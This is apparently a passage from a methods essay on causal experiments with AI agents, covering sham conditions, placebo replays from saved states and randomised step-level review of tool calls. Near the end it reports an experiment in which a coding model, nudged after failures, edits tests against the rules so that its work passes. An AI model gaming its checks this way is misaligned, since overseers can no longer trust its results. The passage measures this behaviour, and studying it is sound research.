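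Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, held the resource limits fixed while changing when the agent received information. Fifteen models attempted 24 simulated office, travel and technical tasks, once with the final information from the start and once with an outdated detail that was explicitly corrected when they first used it. Of the 360 pairs of runs, 52 succeeded only with the final information from the start and 20 succeeded only with the later correction, so the success rate was about 9 percentage points lower with the correction. This experiment also had a single run per condition and no random assignment, but chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result. However, the pairs share only 24 tasks, so they aren't 360 independent observations.

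When the treatment adds material to a run, researchers can use a *sham*, which resembles the real material but lacks the ingredient under study. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, used one in AcquaBench, a benchmark for finding out whether an agent's success depends on coming across the answer during the evaluation. Their main experiment gave three fairly small models 135 questions based on Wikipedia passages, in three conditions:

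- CLEAN contains only the information that the benchmark intends the agent to have.
- GOLD adds a sentence with the correct answer to one of the documents.
- SHAM adds the same sentence to the same document, but with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

Success rates were 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with GOLD than with SHAM. Both conditions give the agent an extra sentence to read, so the extra sentence alone can't explain the difference. But a wrong answer can also mislead the agent. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time with neither sentence, 60% with the correct answer and 38% with the wrong one. The difference between GOLD and SHAM is then 22 points, although the correct answer added only 10. Luo and Peng acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the help from the harm, which is one reason to keep the CLEAN condition.

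As a sham version of testing, experimenters could instruct the agent to write and run a test for a part of the project unrelated to the bug. The agent would take about as many steps and add about as much text to its context, but learn nothing useful about the repair. If agents instructed to write real tests did no better, the content of those tests probably contributes little.

### Trials that randomise whole sessions

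Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, randomises agents on a much larger scale. People use its Agent Arena for their own work, such as writing code or analysing files, and set about 160,000 tasks in one recent week. The software picks the agent's main model at random for each session. A model's treatment effect is the expected result with that model minus the expected result with a model drawn from the whole pool, with each model usually equally likely to be drawn. If better models join the pool, a model's effect can therefore fall even though it performs as well as before.

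Users don't choose the model, so differences in the difficulty of their work should average out. Only the main model has varied so far, so the trial estimates the effects of models, not of behaviours. Arena plans to randomise other components, including the agent's standing instructions. That would allow tests of requests such as "write a test first" on real work, with enough sessions to detect small effects. It would still give only one average effect for the whole session. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomises at individual steps to find out when during a run an intervention helps.

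Even with random assignment, the choice of outcome measure can reintroduce selection bias. At launch, one of Arena's five measures was how many further commands an agent needed to recover from a command-line error. This can be measured only in sessions with an error, so, like GraceBench's recovery score, it depends on how hard each model's errors are to recover from. Counting errors over all sessions would avoid the problem. Arena has since redefined the measure, intending it to reflect how reliably a model uses the command line, and many models' positions shifted as a result (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

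## Experiments that change a step inside a run

The model sees changed instructions at every step of a run, but an engineer often has a narrower question, such as whether an agent whose test has just failed should reread the code or edit it immediately. To answer it, researchers can return to such a moment in a recorded run and try both actions from there. Or they can start new runs and choose between the two actions at random whenever a test fails.

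### Branching from a saved point

Going back to a recorded moment takes five steps:

1. Choose a run and a step in it.
2. Restore the conversation, files and databases to their state just before that step.
3. Carry out a different action, or show the agent a different observation, and let the agent finish on its own. Do this several times.
4. Restore the same state, carry out the agent's original action, and let the agent finish the same number of times.
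5. Subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the change.

All these continuations start from the same prefix, so the task, the model and any trouble the agent was already in cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Replaying the original action serves as a *placebo*, which is needed because a second attempt may go better or worse by chance alone. This replay is easy to leave out because the record already contains one ending for that action.

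Some systems restore a saved copy of the environment, and others rebuild it by repeating the recorded actions. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses the second method when training coding agents. It sends the model's saved responses through the software that normally carries out the model's commands.

Engineers have mostly used branching to debug agents. *DoVer* (2025) edits a plan or message in a failed run by a group of agents, then resumes the run from there to test a guess about why it failed. CausalFlow, by Bonagiri and colleagues, replaces a step and checks whether the run then succeeds. Shah's Causal Agent Replay reruns a changed step many times to estimate a distribution of outcomes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes, however, that Shah's validation used only two synthetic models.

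### One rescued run proves little

Suppose an agent has failed, but would succeed 28% of the time if it tried again from a given step. An engineer replaces the action at that step, lets the agent continue once, and sees it succeed. A useless replacement would produce the same result 28% of the time. If the engineer tries useless replacements at ten such steps, with one continuation each, the chance that at least one appears to fix the run is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or 96%.

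To detect a real improvement from a rate q to a rate p with 80% power, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

continuations. An improvement from 28% to 48% takes about 89 per group. An improvement from 28% to 88% takes only about seven, although the formula is crude for such small numbers. Five continuations per group can therefore reveal a dramatic effect at one step, but not a moderate one.

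### Repairing a failure with one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used branching with a placebo to test how well models diagnose failures. The agents did simulated office work for an online shop, such as calculating refunds for late deliveries. Each of 13 diagnosing models read 62 failed runs and, for each run, named a step and a single replacement action. The software restored the run to that step, checked that every earlier observation was identical, and let the original agent finish five times with the replacement and five times with its own action.

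In one failed run, for example, the agent issued several refunds and emailed the customer, but the email did not pass the automatic check.

| Replacement action | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email (nine models) | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up an order (three models) | 3 of 5 for two models, 1 of 5 for one | 0 of 5 |
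| Step 42: refund a different amount (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Taken alone, five successes against one would only just be significant at the 5% level, and four against one would not be. The evidence for changing the email is stronger because nine models proposed it and all of them did well. The last row shows why the placebo has to start from the same step as the replacement. When the agent repeated its own refund at step 42, it had not yet sent the faulty email, so it could write a better one.

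Averaged over the 62 failures, Grok 4.7's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo (95% interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest gain, 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after Holm's correction. Canale and Soulis calculate that distinguishing two models would take about 84 failures if they were 10 points apart and about 337 if they were 5 points apart. Running more continuations of each failure would help much less than adding failures, since using one continuation instead of five changed a model's average score by only 3.2 points. Many continuations are still necessary to learn about a single step.

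As a placebo, they also replayed the agents' own actions at randomly chosen steps, and 27.7% of those continuations succeeded. This rate is surprisingly high because they had kept a failure only if at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action succeeded. Some of these runs probably passed the filter by luck, since a run with a 30% chance of recovering passes it 53% of the time. A random step can also come before the first irreversible action, so the agent can redo more of the run. Without the placebo, the diagnosing models would have received credit for these recoveries.

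A repair can rescue a run without correcting the original mistake, so its success does not identify that mistake. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could rescue the run. The study also does not show which kind of repair works better, because the diagnosing models chose which kind to use on each failure. Replacements that made the agent read something gained 41.1 points on average, and those that redid the faulty operation gained 46.5, but this comparison has the same selection problem as ordinary records. A fair test would try both kinds from the same prefix.

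A model that can find a mistake after a run may also fail to catch it in time. In a second experiment, models watched the runs step by step and could replace one irreversible action, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's gain was 45.2 points when it intervened after the fact and 30.6 points when it intervened live. Most of its live interventions made the agent read something, often early in the run, and the agent could still make its mistake later.

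### Removing something the agent has read

Researchers can also change what an agent has seen instead of what it does. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) did this with a search agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent found a passage naming the governor, Linda Lingle, and then searched for her name. The passage doesn't mention her party, so a reader given only the passage and the question couldn't answer. But the agent needed the passage to know what to search for next.

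To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 questions, deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. They scored each document by combining how much its deletion worsened the final answer, how much it worsened the next search, and how many extra turns the agent took. They compared this score with the document's static usefulness, meaning how much it improved the answer of a model that saw only the document and the question. Across 23,322 deletions, the rank correlation between the two was −0.026, practically zero. In 35.7% of cases, deleting the document did harm overall even though its static usefulness was zero or negative.

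As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, that percentage adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of the documents had positive static usefulness, and 36.9% had a positive score in the replays, so 35.6% of documents would fall in this group even if the two measures were unrelated.

A more serious problem is that the study replayed each deletion only once and reports no placebo replays, in which all the documents stay in place. It set the temperature to zero, but agents can still vary at that setting, as the two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same Django task did. If replays changed the results at random, about as often for the better as for the worse, we would expect an average effect near zero, many documents that look helpful, and no correlation with static usefulness, and the study found all three. Passages like the one about Lingle surely exist, but we need placebo replays to estimate how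 common they are.

Li, Fu and colleagues (forthcoming, 2027) included such a control in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They studied conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit, and selected 237 where the model did worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", then replayed the user's later messages. The edited replays scored an average of 0.148 higher than the recorded conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the recorded conversations were selected because they had gone badly, so replaying them would tend to raise scores even without an edit. On 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, edited replays scored 0.085 higher than unedited ones (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of the 219 edits, 57 improved the result, 127 left it unchanged and 35 made it worse.

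They also report that 63.7% of the 237 conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement helped. This is weak evidence by itself, because they tested about six replies per conversation. In the control, 16% of edits made the result worse. If chance alone improved results that often, 65% of conversations (1 − 0.84⁶) would contain an edit that seemed to help. In each of 60 conversations, they also reran the edit with the largest effect two more times. Only 43 of those 60 edits changed the result in the same direction in all three runs, even at temperature zero.

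*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) is a good example of following up a correlation with an experiment. Models that spent more of their written reasoning on approaches they later abandoned gave more wrong answers. That could be because abandoned approaches do harm or because hard questions produce more of them. To test whether they do harm, the researchers took incorrect chains of reasoning and cut them off just after an abandoned approach. The model then continued eight times from each of three versions: the original text, the text without that approach, and the text with a short summary in its place. Deleting the approach improved accuracy significantly, so abandoned reasoning seems to keep influencing the model even after it has turned back. The original text serves as the control, and there is no environment to restore because the model only writes text. Deleting an equally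 long passage of ordinary reasoning would show whether shortening the text also helps.

### Starting from another run's steps

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) started new runs with steps copied from an earlier run on the same task. The tasks covered eight scientific areas, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown substances, and agents solved each task in 20% to 80% of ordinary runs. The researchers copied either the first one or two steps of a successful or failed run, or all but the last one or two. The software reran the copied tool calls so that the environment matched the history. Each condition had 15 trials per task, usually with a different earlier run each time.

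On routine work such as building a machine-learning model, agents succeeded more often than usual when given just one or two steps from a successful run, while steps from failed runs made little difference. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out a molecule's structure, agents improved only when given nearly all of a successful run.

This is a real effect of starting from those steps, but sorting the source runs by outcome makes some gain almost inevitable. Let V be the agent's chance of success from a given beginning. Good beginnings lead to success more often, so they are overrepresented among successful runs. The average V among those runs is

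mean of V + (variance of V) / (mean of V).

If half of all beginnings lead to success 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, 50% of runs succeed overall. New runs continued from the beginnings of successful runs will then succeed 58% of the time, and those continued from the beginnings of failed runs 42% of the time. A gain like this shows that the early steps matter, but not which ones or why.

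The lack of an early gain on the harder tasks also has more than one possible explanation. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the agents' failures mainly to the underlying model, which may be unable to use a good start. But successful and failed runs may also begin similarly, for example by requesting the same measurements, so that starting from a successful run would help little. With 15 trials, the standard error for a single task is up to 13 percentage points, so even large differences on individual tasks could be due to chance. The gains from nearly complete runs are unsurprising, because those runs contain most of the solution.

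### A coin flip at every tool call

Sawarni and colleagues randomised steps while runs were in progress, so they didn't need to restore anything. In one of their benchmarks, τ-bench Retail, an agent helps simulated customers with their orders. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the software recorded the proposal and flipped a coin. On heads, a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed the call and could approve it, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. On tails, the software carried out the call without review.

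They estimate three different effects of review. Suppose every run has two tool calls, and reviewing either one would catch the same mistake. Runs succeed 80% of the time with at least one review and 50% with none.

| Effect | First call | Second call | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review, with later reviews still random | 80 − 65 = 15 | 15 | 15 on average |
| One review, with no later reviews | 80 − 50 = 30 | 15 | 22.5 on average |
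| Reviewing both calls instead of neither | | | 80 − 50 = 30 |

If later reviews are still random, a run without a first review has a 50% chance of getting the second, so it succeeds 65% of the time. The second review adds 30 percentage points when there was no first review and nothing when there was, or 15 on average. The gain from a whole policy is therefore not the sum of its single effects. If the first review's effect is measured with no later reviews, the two single effects add up to 45 points, but reviewing both calls gains only 30.

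All three estimates rest on four assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The result of a run is the one that its particular sequence of reviews would produce.
- **Sequential exchangeability.** Given the history so far, reviews are unrelated to how the run would turn out, which the coin flip guarantees.
- **Positivity, or overlap.** The coin flip guarantees this too, since every call can go either way.
- **No interference.** Reviews in one run don't affect other runs.

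For the effect of one review with later reviews still random, these assumptions are enough. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed calls would already give a fair estimate. To make it more precise, Sawarni and colleagues first predict each run's chance of success from its history, using a model fitted to other runs. Let m₁ and m₀ be the predictions with and without a review, and Y the actual result. Because each option has a probability of one half, the score is

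m₁ − m₀ + 2(Y − m₁) for a reviewed call, and

m₁ − m₀ − 2(Y − m₀) for an unreviewed one.

The average score is correct even if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the predictions are 60% with review and 50% without, but the true rates are 70% and 50%. Reviewed calls then score 0.1 + 2 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.3 on average, and unreviewed calls score 0.1. The average of the two is 0.2, which is the true effect of 20 percentage points.

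The other two effects are harder to estimate, because few runs happen to follow any particular policy. With ten tool calls, only one run in 1,024 would have no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit a model of how the effect of a review depends on features such as the proposed tool and earlier errors, and use the model to subtract the effects of reviews that the policy would not include. This also assumes that the model has the right form.

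They checked this model on τ-bench Retail, where GPT-5 nano made 2,280 runs with random reviews. They chose nine policies, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else, and tried each one directly in 456 new runs. The model and the direct tests both found gains for all nine, and the direct estimate fell within the model's 95% interval for eight of them. This supports the model, though intervals from 456 runs are too wide to rule out moderate errors.

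In the same experiment, having GPT-6 Luna review one call helped GPT-5 nano both when it was looking something up and when it was changing a record. The gains were clear for identifying customers, retrieving orders, cancelling orders and changing items, but not for catalogue searches or payment changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect overall, but reviewing requests for account details helped. These estimates are for assigning a review, whether or not it changed the call. They don't show that either agent would gain from reviewing its own calls.

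The second benchmark, ToolSandbox, has agents use a simulated phone and gives partial credit for incomplete work. In 3,096 runs of GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call for time or calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Among these calls, reviewing those that build a timestamp from a date and time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). These are points on the benchmark's score, not percentage points of success.

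The timestamp result is worth following up, but it could easily be due to chance. The benchmark has 33 tools, and the intervals don't account for testing many of them. A simple correction for 33 comparisons widens the interval to about −2 to +16. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using such results to choose promising tools, then testing those tools in a new randomised trial.

Randomising every step doesn't make different steps comparable. In a third experiment, a Qwen model worked on programming problems, some with contradictory tests. After a failed attempt, it sometimes received a note encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The note increased violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9). The agent may be more easily influenced when it has only one attempt left. But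 the intervals for the two estimates overlap, and only runs that had failed five times reached the later point, so those runs may differ from the others in ways that also affect how the agent responds.

### Forced and chosen actions

An action that helps when an agent chooses it may do harm when an experimenter imposes it. For example, a hypothetical agent can either reread or edit after a failed test. When it chooses for itself, it rereads in 40% of runs, and 70% of those succeed. It edits in the other 60%, and 50% of those succeed, so its overall success rate is 58%. In an experiment, forcing it to reread every time lowers that rate to 55%, and forcing it to edit every time lowers it to 52%.

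Rereading seems to be worth 3 points. But the 55% combines moments when the agent would have reread anyway with moments when it would have edited:

55% = 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × x, so x = 45%.

Forcing the agent to reread when it was about to edit therefore lowered its success rate from 50% to 45%. By the same calculation, forcing it to edit when it was about to reread lowered its success rate from 70% to 55%. When the agent chooses for itself, it succeeds 58% of the time, which is better than always rereading or always editing at this step. A developer who required rereading because of the 3-point effect would make the agent worse.

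This calculation works because there are only two actions. With three or more, there are too many unknowns, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that observations and ordinary experiments together generally can't determine the effect of one action on agents that intended another. The solution it describes is to find out what the agent intends, then randomise separately for each intention. This is much easier with software than with people, because researchers can let the agent propose an action, record it, and then decide at random whether to carry it out, as Sawarni and colleagues did with reviews.

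An imposed action can also include information that the agent lacked. In *ReplayRCA*, models that had read the whole failed run supplied the replacements, and one of the successful emails stated the exact refund amount. That email's success doesn't show that the agent would have benefited from deciding to write another email. An imposed action may also come without the reasoning that would normally lead to it, which could make the agent use the result less well.

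### What a restored run leaves out

The conversation contains only what the agent has seen, but the environment may hold much more, such as an order the agent never opened. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) shows that researchers don't have to reconstruct this hidden state from the text if their system saves and restores it exactly. They can then estimate the intended effect by replaying from the saved states, provided that the hidden state is unrelated to the agent's choice among runs with the same history.

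Exact restoration is realistic in a simulator. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a physics simulator in which the same actions and random seed always reproduce the same past. Restoration is much harder on live systems, where a payment may have gone through or a website may have changed since the recorded run. In the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) list hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as obstacles. *DoVer* reports that even adding restore points to existing agent software took considerable work.

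A placebo partly protects against imperfect restoration, because the flaws affect both groups. If a login has expired, for example, both groups have to log in again. But the experiment then measures an action's effect on agents that have just lost their login, which may differ from its effect in the original run. Researchers can check whether restoration affects success by pausing some live runs, restoring copies, and comparing how often the copies and the originals succeed.

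### From one step to a habit

Even a precisely measured effect of a behaviour at one step may not hold when the agent repeats it. Rereading the code after one failed test might raise the success rate by 4 points and take three steps. An agent that reread the code after each of ten failed tests would use 30 steps, which could leave too few for the repair. It would also tend to learn less from later rereadings. Lee's proposed experiment would steer copies of runs towards the usual tools when they are 75% complete, so it would measure the effect of using those tools in the last quarter of a run, not throughout.

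To measure the effect of a habit, researchers have to apply it at every relevant step and let the rest of the run follow from it, as Sawarni and colleagues did when they tried their nine policies directly. A coding experiment could do the same for rereading. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, software would make the agent reread after every failed test. In the other runs, the agent would be free to decide. Unlike an instruction to reread, this would guarantee that the agent does so and would leave the prompt unchanged until the first failed test.
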